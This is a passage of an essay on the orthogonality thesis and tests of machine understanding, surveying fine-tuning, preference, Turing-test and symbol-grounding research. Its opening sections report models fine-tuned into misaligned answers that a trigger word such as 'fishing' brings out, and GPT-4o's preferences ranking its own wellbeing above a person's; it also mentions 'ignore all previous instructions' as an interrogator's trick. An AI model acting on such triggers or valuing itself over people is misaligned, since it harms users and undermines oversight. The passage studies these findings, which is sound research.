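Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mixture of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. Afterwards the models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip, but they gave some harmful answers when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead. An agent whose final goal was to hurt people would have no reason to answer the ordinary questions harmlessly.

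It seems more natural to say that the word "fishing" brings out a character the model has learned to play than that the model has goals that apply only in certain contexts. People also behave differently in different settings, but a soldier who kills only in war can usually explain what war has to do with it, whereas nothing about fishing makes harm more worthwhile.

The same problem makes it hard to know when a model has recovered. Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on secure code, and after 35 short training steps it gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. These models also looked well behaved on the usual questions but could still give misaligned answers when asked to write them as a Python string.

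Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that a capable model can behave badly, but only indirect evidence about final goals. A defender of the orthogonality thesis must still argue that a machine that can play a villain convincingly in one answer could also pursue a villain's goal for years.

### Do abler models want the same things?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something closer to a goal. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would come out as indifferent. They then looked for utilities that would account for each model's choices:

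P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome to the model, and σ² is how much that utility varies between occasions. Φ is the cumulative standard normal curve, which turns the result into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model should choose x half the time. If μx exceeds μy by an amount equal to the denominator, it should choose x about 84% of the time.

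This formula predicted the choices of more capable models better, and those models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that chose at random in each of these three comparisons would have circular preferences 25% of the time, because two of the eight equally likely patterns are circular. For the largest models the figure was below 1%. This supports Taylor's claim that values tend to become more consistent as intelligence grows.

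More capable models also had preferences more similar to each other's. This is the best evidence in these studies against the practical version of the thesis, because it means ability helps predict what a model prefers. But it comes from comparing models whose training differed in many ways. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text. If so, equally capable models trained on different text might not agree at all.

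The models also did not agree on anything especially admirable. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. If asked directly, it might deny preferring one country's people to another's.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences. They used a language model to simulate an assembly of citizens drawn from US census data, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make the same choices as the assembly. The share of matching choices rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. So the model's ability didn't fix its preferences, but the change was modest and moved it towards ordinary human opinions that it mostly shared already. Training a model to prefer paperclips to people might be much harder.

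It is also unclear how much ability the model kept. Mazeika and colleagues measured how often it picked its highest-ranked option when it could answer freely. The rate fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, but it measures how closely the model's answers followed its preferences, not how well it could reason.

"Preference" describes these results better than "goal". A model can rank a fall in poverty above a kayak and never do anything about poverty. When answering freely, the largest models chose their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time, for example when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire. But naming a painting is easy, and having a goal also requires continuing to work towards it when that is difficult.

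### Do abler models fail by pursuing the wrong goal?

When a model makes a mistake, it may be aiming consistently at the wrong thing or it may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate the two by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that gives 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so the error is all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", and they use versions of this calculation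 suited to multiple-choice questions and computer code.

Researchers tested models including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more of its error came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also more erratic, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. In one case, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time the researchers asked it about being disconnected.

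The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less erratic on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error from variance stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

This is compatible with the finding that more capable models have more consistent preferences, because the two studies measure different things. A model can rank outcomes consistently and still make unpredictable mistakes in a long programming task. A model can also be more "incoherent" and still make smaller errors, because incoherence here means the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3. Variance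 makes up 20% of the small model's error and 75% of the larger one's, even though the larger model has both lower bias and lower variance.

The study also provides little evidence about what would happen if a model did have the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, where they saw no serious mismatch between what developers wanted and what developers rewarded. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if there were such a mismatch. They also compared models without changing any model's conduct, so we can't tell from their results whether ability would survive such a change.

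Goals may be hard to instil in a model. Very few of the ways a complicated system could behave amount to steadily pursuing one objective, so developers shouldn't expect a model to do this unless they work hard at it. That seems right, but it would be as true of the goal of promoting human welfare as of the goal of making paperclips. The difficulty could mean that fewer machines have final goals, but it wouldn't make intelligent machines any more likely to have good ones.

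### Does moral behaviour emerge with ability?

Most people who use a language model find it polite and reasonably considerate, and Heylighen thinks this is because models absorb human values from text. According to a broader argument posted online in 2026, some moral reasoning emerges in any agent that pursues a goal. Even a paperclip maximiser has to rank its possible actions by how well they serve its goal. If a new process might double production but might also end it forever, the machine must decide whether the risk is justified. On this view, these are value judgements, and they weaken the orthogonality thesis.

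But even on this argument, the final goal can be as arbitrary as before. These judgements are only about means to an end, like a chess program's preference for protecting its queen. The model trained on bad car advice could still list several ways to make money quickly, but that ability did not stop it from including robbery.

The argument also suggests that a machine with thousands of competing goals would be safer, because it would have to weigh so many considerations before doing anything drastic. If each new goal doubled the work, 1,000 goals would take about 10^301 steps. But this assumes the machine insists on the best possible compromise, which Simon's account of bounded rationality gives no reason to expect. People also have many competing goals, and they still start wars.

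The fine-tuning results are a stronger reply to the argument that current models' good behavior is evidence against the orthogonality thesis. The misaligned copies were trained on all the human writing that the well-behaved ones were, plus a few thousand bad examples. If good behavior came from ability or from training on so much human writing, those examples shouldn't undo it while leaving test scores intact.

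Most of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models never became consistently misaligned from insecure code, and Wang and colleagues quickly restored good conduct in their work. A critic could still argue from these results that good conduct is the more natural state for a capable model. This may be true of models that companies have already trained to behave well. But reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tried it on, so resistance to one set of bad examples doesn't imply resistance to others.

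A stronger argument for critics is that fine-tuning brought out characters who were already in the training text. Stories are full of villains who lie, rob and want to rule the world, and a little fine-tuning is enough to make a model imitate them. Far fewer characters care only about paperclips. These experiments show that a capable model can adopt good or bad conduct that humans have written about, but the thesis covers a much wider range of final goals.

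## What do tests of machine understanding require a machine to have?

People disagree about whether language models understand any of what they say. Since 1950, researchers and philosophers have proposed tests to settle such questions. If no machine could pass a good test without a body, that would be some evidence that understanding requires one. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the test might demand something that understanding doesn't require, as a medical exam would if it included a sprint. A test can also be too easy. If a medical exam never changed its questions, some bad doctors could pass by memorizing the answers.

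### Turing's imitation game

The best-known test comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss, with a party game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to identify the person.

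Players type their answers so that their looks and voices don't count. Turing saw no point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin, and he didn't want to penalise it for doing badly in beauty contests. The interrogator can ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's examples, a player takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine might need to make mistakes like this on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it's a machine.

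Turing compared the game to an oral exam, which can reveal whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined questioning a machine about its sonnet, which compared someone to a summer's day. The machine explained that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing thought that if a machine could keep this up, we would have much the same reason to believe it thinks as we have with other people. But he accepted that a machine might lose the game because it thinks very differently from a person, so losing is only weak evidence that a machine can't think.

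Passing Turing's test doesn't require brain-like workings either. Computers and nervous systems both use electricity, but Turing points out that Charles Babbage designed an entirely mechanical general-purpose computer in the 1830s. Nerves respond to continuous changes and digital computers move in steps, but Turing argues that an interrogator couldn't use this difference to tell a machine from a person.

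To build a machine that could win the imitation game, Turing suggested starting with a simple "child machine" and educating it. The machine wouldn't have legs and might not have eyes, but he thought this hardly mattered. He cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a baby but could still be educated because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. But Keller could touch, taste and move, so she is better evidence that a learner can do without sight and hearing than without a body. Her education also depended on a teacher, so a machine might need some social life to learn even if it didn't need legs.

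Turing proposed two ways to start teaching a machine. One was to begin with something abstract, such as chess. The other was to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He didn't know which would work better and thought researchers should try both.

### Could only something that has lived as we do pass?

The cognitive scientist Robert French thinks Turing was wrong to separate physical abilities from intellectual ones. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) agrees that any machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but argues that it would need to have experienced the world as people do in order to pass. He imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its philosophers decide that a machine can definitely fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on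 a radar screen. Helicopters and bats would fail this test because it tests for flying like a seagull, just as, French says, Turing's tests for thinking like a human.

French would identify the machine by asking what he calls subcognitive questions, which reveal unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. The interrogator might ask how good "Flugly" would be as a name for a teddy bear or a glamorous film star, or how well a pile of dry leaves would serve as a hiding place. She asks a group of people 50 to 100 such questions beforehand, then picks as the human the player whose answers are closer to the group's average. She could also measure how much faster each player recognises "butter" as a word after seeing "bread".

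A body shapes these associations. French imagines people exactly like us except that their eyes are on their knees. They would have different associations with crawling, cycling and long trousers, and enough questions would distinguish them from us, although the position of their eyes has nothing to do with intelligence. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he concludes that a harder test that also compares bodies is unnecessary, because only a physical, social and behavioural copy of a human could pass the ordinary one.

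The computer scientist Peter Turney soon showed that a program without a body could answer some of French's questions. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to find out how often words appear near each other. To rate "Flugly", he counted how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared within ten words of "actress", "accountant" or "bear":

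| Question | Pages with a match | Pages searched | Share | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 0.008% | 1 |
| Accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 0.018% | 2 |
| Teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 0.083% | 10 |

French had given the same order. Turney had set the lowest share to score 1 and the highest 10 in advance, so only the order means much, and the actress's score depends on a single page. He also turned each question into a search by hand. Even so, the program had no physical experience of teddy bears, and its answers came entirely from what people had written.

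*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) questions whether a program that depends on so much text counts as disembodied. The people who wrote the text had bodies, and the program might be useless without them. But this changes French's claim, which was that the machine itself would need to have lived as we do. Turney's program only needed access to text written by people who had.

### Machines that passed

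In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025) reported the first good evidence that a machine could pass the standard three-player test. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers, and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person.

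They told some of the models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some background information. They told others to play a particular character, a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and usually replies in fewer than five words. They also included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human:

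| Machine | All games | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with character | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with character | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without character | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without character | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without character | 21% | 17% | 25% |

GPT-4.5 with the character seemed human more often than the humans did. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Interrogators were right about GPT-4.5 without the character 64% of the time, so even this version met his standard overall, though not among the students. They failed to spot ELIZA 23% of the time, close to the 30% that Turing's standard requires, which suggests that the standard was rather low.

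The result counts against French's view that a machine would need a human life to get through an ordinary conversation. In half the games, interrogators asked about things like opinions, emotions, humour and experiences, and questions about human experience were among the least effective at exposing the machine. Interrogators did better with tricks that exploit the way chatbots work rather than their lack of a body, such as saying something bizarre or telling the player to ignore all previous instructions.

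But French had a more probing test in mind, which would compare the players' answers to 100 questions with the results of a poll. Jones and Bergen made no such comparison, and their median game contained only eight messages. They suggest that longer games or expert interrogators might be harder for a machine. French's prediction about a long test designed to catch machines could still be right, although Turney's results and Jones and Bergen's both make it less plausible.

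Passing did require social skill, or a good imitation of it. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a player was human. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, and they didn't expect an AI to be. Jones and Bergen therefore say that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, which isn't the same as intelligence.

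People may also be too ready to see a mind behind fluent language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The same paper argues that Turing never claimed that passing his test logically guarantees thought, although French attributes such a claim to him. If passing is only evidence of thought, passing after five minutes of small talk is weak evidence.

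### Could a machine pass without understanding anything?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people sometimes use "Turing test" for any test that uses behaviour to judge whether something has a mind. Some philosophers think no such test, however long or searching, could be enough to show that something has a mind.

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could pass a conversation test without being intelligent. A person can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation in which the machine's replies make sense. Whatever the interrogator types, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would pass an hour-long test, but only by looking up answers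 that other people thought of.

Nobody could build this machine, because, as Heylighen's calculation about chatbots showed, even fairly short answers have far too many possible versions to list. A real machine that passes the test therefore can't be using Block's method, so passing is still evidence of something more impressive. Block's point is that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers as well as on its behaviour. This means the machine has to do something better than look up the answers, but it doesn't follow that it has to work like a brain or have a body.

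*Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) retells John Searle's much-debated Chinese room argument from 1980. In it, a computer program corresponds in Chinese so well that nobody ever suspects it isn't a person. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and follows the program's instructions himself. He looks up incoming symbols by their shapes and sends out the symbols the rules specify. His replies are as good as the computer's, but he doesn't understand a word. If following the program doesn't make Searle understand Chinese, he argues, it can't make a computer understand it either.

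The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. No single part of a brain is expected to understand Chinese, so the whole system of Searle, rules and paper may understand it even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he says he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Defenders of the systems reply can say that a second mind would then exist in Searle's head, one that understands Chinese but can't tell him so in English. Harnad dismissed this as science fiction, but later granted that it is logically possible. Searle's example is also science fiction, because if an answer took a trillion steps and he did one per second, he would need more than 30,000 years to write it. We have no experience of anyone memorising and following such a program, so we should be careful about trusting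 our intuitions about what would happen.

According to the robot reply, Searle is right that shuffling symbols isn't enough for understanding, but a computer in a robot with cameras and arms could connect the Chinese word for "hamburger" to actual hamburgers. Searle answers that he could sit inside the robot too. The cameras would send him more symbols, and some of the symbols he sent out would move the arms, but he still wouldn't know what any of them meant.

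Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, think a program could overcome the Chinese room objection by acting on its surroundings and learning from the results. This is similar to the robot reply, but the program wouldn't need a robot body because its surroundings could be digital. Searle could give the same answer he gave to the robot reply, since he could follow rules for operating a web browser without knowing what he was doing.

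If Searle is right, a machine can pass a conversation test without understanding. He thought a machine would need the same causal powers as a brain to understand. He didn't think adding a body would be enough, and his argument doesn't show that it would be.

### Harnad's Total Turing Test

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepts Searle's argument about programs but thinks it fails against robots. Searle can take a computer's place because a program is the same whoever runs it, but he can't take the place of a robot's camera in the same way. If he receives only the camera's output, something else is doing the robot's seeing, so he isn't the whole system. If he looks at the hamburger in front of the camera himself, he sees it. Harnad's argument resembles the systems reply, but Searle can't answer it by memorising the rules, because that wouldn't let him take over the camera's role.

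Harnad proposed the Total Turing Test. To pass, a robot must be able to do everything that people can do with objects and with each other, so well that people can't tell it from a person. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), he adds that it must be able to keep this up for a lifetime, because fooling most people once proves nothing. The robot therefore needs a body and social skills as well as language.

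Harnad thinks that even the written test implicitly requires a body, because someone could enclose a photograph with a letter and ask about the blue object in it. He knows of no species that has language but can't act in the world, though many act without language. He also doubts that anything could discuss objects sensibly for a lifetime if it knew about them only from "hearsay", because its words would have to connect to something besides more words.

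His unpublished story *The Turing Test (draft)* illustrates this. A robot called Christian exchanges emails with 100 people for a year each, and one of them falls in love with him. Christian spends the whole time in a dark room, with no sensory input except email. But before the test, his makers let him see, touch and handle things and brought him up among the staff of a laboratory. In this story, a machine needs a body to acquire understanding but doesn't have to use the body while it talks.

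Language models are an awkward case for Harnad. They learned to discuss everyday objects mostly from text, which is much like hearsay. Many can now comment on photographs too, although he would say that a computer connected to a camera is no longer just a computer. In notes published with the story, he calls GPT "a non-starter" because it only extends patterns in what people have written. His claim about what conversation requires gets weaker the longer such models talk sensibly about things they have never touched, although he can reply that nobody has tested one for a lifetime.

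The Total Turing Test also seems too hard. A completely paralysed person can understand a great deal but be unable to pick up a cup. Harnad answers a similar point about blindness by saying that researchers should model the normal case first. That is reasonable advice for explaining the human mind, but it means that a machine could fail the test and still understand things. He also holds that no behaviour can show for certain that anything other than oneself has a mind. If so, adding robotic abilities to the test makes the comparison with people more complete but still doesn't prove that a machine has a mind.

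Harnad considers also requiring a machine's internal workings to match a brain's. He asks the reader to imagine nine friends of 40 years who all turn out to be artificial. Three have nothing like a brain inside, three have synthetic parts that work exactly like neurons, and three are made of real biological molecules. He thinks nobody should take away the rights of any of them, and concludes that a brain-like interior is too strict a requirement. The example is better evidence of how we should treat such machines than of which ones understand, since we might rightly protect all nine because we couldn't be sure about any of them.

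### Learning by acting on a screen

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, requires a machine to act but not to have a body. The machine enters a series of unfamiliar game-like environments on a screen, without instructions. It has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as success and then achieve it. The test is meant to measure how well a machine learns something new, and even a model that had memorised the whole internet would still have to work out each game.

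According to the foundation, people can solve every environment. When it released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. It reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. These scores depend partly on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The 62.7% comes from the standard harness the foundation uses to compare different companies' models. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model.

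The later scores are strong evidence that lacking a body was not what made language models so bad at learning through action in March, since the newer models have no bodies either. The scores also fit Ma and Narayanan's view that an agent can learn about cause and effect in any environment that responds consistently to what it does. Someone who counts simulated bodies could reply that whatever the model controls on the screen is its body, but embodiment would then be very easy to achieve and would no longer distinguish robots from software.

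A good score on the games is evidence that a model can understand a new situation well enough to act in it, which is an important part of understanding. The score doesn't show that the model understands people or physical objects. The games are also simpler than the world, and no other player takes offense or changes the rules.

### Looking inside and checking for consistency

Block's argument gives a reason to examine how a machine produces its answers. One way is to look for a world model. Researchers train a simple program, called a probe, to read facts about some domain from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the network contains the information but may not use it, so researchers also change the activity to see whether the network's answers change as they should.

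Li and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Using probes, they could identify from the model's internal activity which squares were empty and which held black or white discs. When they altered this activity to represent a different position, the model generally predicted moves that were legal in the new position. A lookup table like Block's would contain no such representation to alter.

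A machine can pass this kind of test without a body, social skill or anything like neurons. Researchers have to know what to look for, which is easy for a board with 64 squares but much harder for a concept like "fragile" or "promise". The test also doesn't show whether a model's internal map is connected to anything in particular outside the model.

Researchers can also check whether a model can use the concepts it defines. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks, Vafa and colleagues asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to recognise examples, write their own or edit existing ones. Models often gave a correct definition and then failed to apply it. In one case, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

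An exam for people can be short because a student who answers a few well-chosen questions correctly has usually understood the subject. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that we can't assume this about models, which may fail in ways that no student would. This is a problem for Turing's oral exam too. We might learn a lot about a student from a good explanation of why "a spring day" wouldn't scan, but not much about a machine unless it can also write a line that scans.

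The failures don't show that models need bodies. A model that has never heard a rhyme might be at a disadvantage with poetry, but hearing seems less likely to help it apply a concept from game theory. Later models may also do better, and if they do so without bodies, something other than the lack of a body must explain the earlier failures.

The table shows what a machine must have to pass each test. French claims that passing his version requires a body, but Turney's results cast doubt on this.

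| Test | What the machine must do | Body? | Social skill? | Brain-like workings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a person in typed conversation | No | Yes | No |
| French's searching version | Match people's unconscious associations | Yes, according to French | Yes, including a shared culture | Human-like associations, but not necessarily neurons |
| Harnad's Total Turing Test | Do everything people can do, for a lifetime | Yes | Yes | No |
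| Harnad's test with matching internal workings | Pass the Total Turing Test and work like a brain inside | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games by playing them | No, unless controlling something on a screen counts | No | No |
| Search for a world model | Represent a domain internally and use the representation | No | No | No |
| Potemkin test | Apply the concepts it can define | No | No | No |

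## Can a machine trained only on text attach meaning to words?

The language model that learned Othello from lists of moves developed an internal map of the board, although it was never shown a board or a disc. We can ask whether the map itself was about Othello, or whether only the researchers who read it connected it to the game. The same question arises for a chatbot trained on a million sentences about lemons but never exposed to a lemon. Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) is the classic statement of this puzzle.

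### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad imagines someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition she looks up leads only to more symbols she doesn't understand. If she already speaks another language, the task is very hard but perhaps not hopeless. Harnad thinks scholars could decipher ancient scripts only because they already had a language and knew something about the world. But if Chinese has to be her first language, he thinks she can't succeed. A computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as this first-language learner.

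Searle used his Chinese room to ask whether a program understands anything. Harnad asks the narrower question of how a machine's symbols could mean something to the machine, and not just to the people who read them.

His own solution begins with the senses. Someone who looks at horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on her retinas, and she uses these to tell one horse from another and judge how alike they are. She can't use the copies alone to identify which animals are horses, because there are too many of them and they are too similar to copies of other things. She also has to learn a filter that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" then names whatever passes the filter. Once she has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, she can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes".

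Most words could therefore get their meaning from other words. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, reports that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. If the dictionary had 50,000 words, a learner could learn 98% of them by reading. The dispute about language models concerns the other 2%, which on Harnad's view a learner must ground by recognising and handling the things they name.

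Language models are trained on recipes, quarrels and accident reports as well as definitions. In these texts, the way people combine words partly reflects how things go together in the world. Harnad doesn't think this helps, because a larger collection of words is still only words. Whether he is right depends on what a very clever reader could and couldn't learn from such a collection.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

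In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU*, which argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. By form they mean the marks or sounds themselves. By meaning they mean the relation between those marks and what a speaker intends to communicate. Their main example goes as follows:

1. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through a cable on the seabed.
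2. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict how the second islander will reply to the first.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and starts answering the first islander itself. Its small talk is convincing because it has seen many similar exchanges.
4. The islander invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus can't build anything, but a reply like "Great idea!" may satisfy her.
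5. A bear attacks the islander. She has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus never learned what the messages meant, and that the islander supplied the meaning herself when its replies made sense.

In the last step, Bender and Koller predict that a learner without meaning will fail in an emergency, but this depends on how much the octopus has read. Two islanders might never have mentioned bears, but if most of the internet had passed through the cable, the octopus would have seen plenty of advice about bears and many descriptions of what people can do with sticks. Today's language models can give sensible answers to the islander's question. Bender and Koller could choose a stranger emergency that nobody has written about, but a model that handled it would be using words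 correctly in a new case, which is the usual evidence that someone understands them.

If good replies aren't enough, the argument needs another reason to deny that the octopus grasps meaning. *Climbing towards NLU* appeals to communicative intent, and *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* develops a similar idea. The same words can express different things on different occasions, so something has to determine which is meant. If a friend says "I'll meet you at the bank", her intention determines whether she means the side of a river or a financial institution. According to this argument, language models have no intentions that could determine what their words mean.

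This argument may show that a chatbot doesn't mean anything by its words in the way a friend does, but it is less clear that the words themselves are meaningless. A computer in a railway station can put together the announcement "The 9.15 is late" without intending anything, and passengers who hear it learn that their train is late. A defender of the argument could say that the words get their meaning from the engineers and other English speakers. The question is then what a machine would need for its words to have meaning that didn't come from people.

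*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) answers the octopus thought experiment with another one. Implants record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth, and engineers train a network on the recordings to predict what comes next, perhaps five seconds at a time. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, so it would have all the sensory associations that the octopus lacks. But like the octopus, it would never have touched a ball and would only have records of other people's interactions with the world.

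The example shows that two complaints about the octopus are easy to confuse. One is that text leaves out too much, which richer data could fix. The other is that the octopus has no contact of its own with the islands, which no number of recordings would change.

### What could a perfect reader recover?

A mathematical result from 2021 addresses the first complaint. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith consider a learner that sees expressions in an unknown language and can ask whether any two have the same value in a given context. Real text offers hints of this kind, such as when a programmer writes a line asserting that two quantities are equal, or when an encyclopedia writer explains that the Morning Star is Venus.

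The learner has to give each expression an internal code. It succeeds if the codes alone are enough to determine whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. It doesn't have to work out what that value is.

Merrill and his colleagues prove that the learner can always succeed if every expression has the same value in every context, as in arithmetic. The learner lists every expression in a fixed order, starting with the shortest, and labels each one with the first expression on the list that has the same value. "2 + 2" and "8 / 2" both get the label "4".

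But when values do depend on context, no computer program can succeed for some languages. Suppose the learner meets the expression "n is below the limit", where the context fixes n but nothing reveals the limit. It tests the expression with n set to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to a million, and the expression is true every time. There may be no limit, or the limit may be two million. The learner has to stop testing at some point, and it can then be wrong about a context it hasn't tested.

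The second result raises a concern about language models because ordinary language is full of expressions whose values change, such as "here", "my sister" and "the tall one". But the result depends on a very strict standard. The learner fails if it makes a single mistake across infinitely many contexts, and people couldn't meet this standard either. The proof also shows only that there are some languages on which every program fails, not that English is one of them.

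The first result is also less encouraging than it looks. It assumes that the learner can ask about any pair of expressions and always get a true answer, whereas real text has gaps and is often false. A successful learner would also know that "2 + 2" and "4" match, but would not need to know that they are about numbers. The theorem therefore leaves open whether matching expressions is enough for meaning.

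### Does meaning lie in the relations between concepts?

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of what we call meaning comes from relations among concepts. On their view, according to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025), a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, not from a direct link to things. "Bachelor", for instance, is tied to "unmarried" and "man". A language model's internal states are also systematically related to one another, so on this view they could have the same sort of meaning.

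The view works well for words that don't refer to objects. Someone who knows which conclusions follow from "A and B" seems to know everything there is to know about "and", as Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. The view also explains how "unicorn" can mean something although there are no unicorns.

The view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words has more trouble with names and words for ordinary things than with some other words. If a distant planet were exactly like ours, with its own Paris on its own Seine, every sentence written there about Paris would match one written here, so the word would have the same relations to other words on both planets. Yet our word would still refer to our Paris, and relations between words can't explain why. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly object that many different networks of concepts could be consistent, so something outside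 a network has to explain why it fits our world.

Relations can still carry a lot of information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2021 study in which Liétard and colleagues used the internal activity of language models to predict the GPS coordinates of cities and which countries share a border. The predictions were better than chance for every model, and better for larger models. In a 2022 study, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of how words such as "left" and "north" matched positions in a grid made of text characters. It could then apply related words to new grids, even rotated ones.

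These findings suggest that a model can learn the layout of part of the world from text. But a map of Paris is about our Paris, rather than an identical city elsewhere, because of how someone made it. If words get their meaning the same way, whether a language model attaches meaning to them depends on how its internal states formed.

### The vector grounding problem

Language models represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call the puzzle about them the vector grounding problem. They think researchers have confused five things called grounding:

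| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations | "Football" and an image of a pitch |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation and another's | Two people settling which dog they mean |
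| Epistemic | A word and stored information | "Dog" and a database of facts about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve the grounding problem, because other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. This objection applies even to Harnad's solution. If "horse" gets its meaning from a sensory image of a horse, we still need to know what makes the image about horses. Harnad's answer in 1990 was that the image is connected to horses by causes and by the person's history of dealing with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière also rely on causes and history, but they don't think the history has to involve a body.

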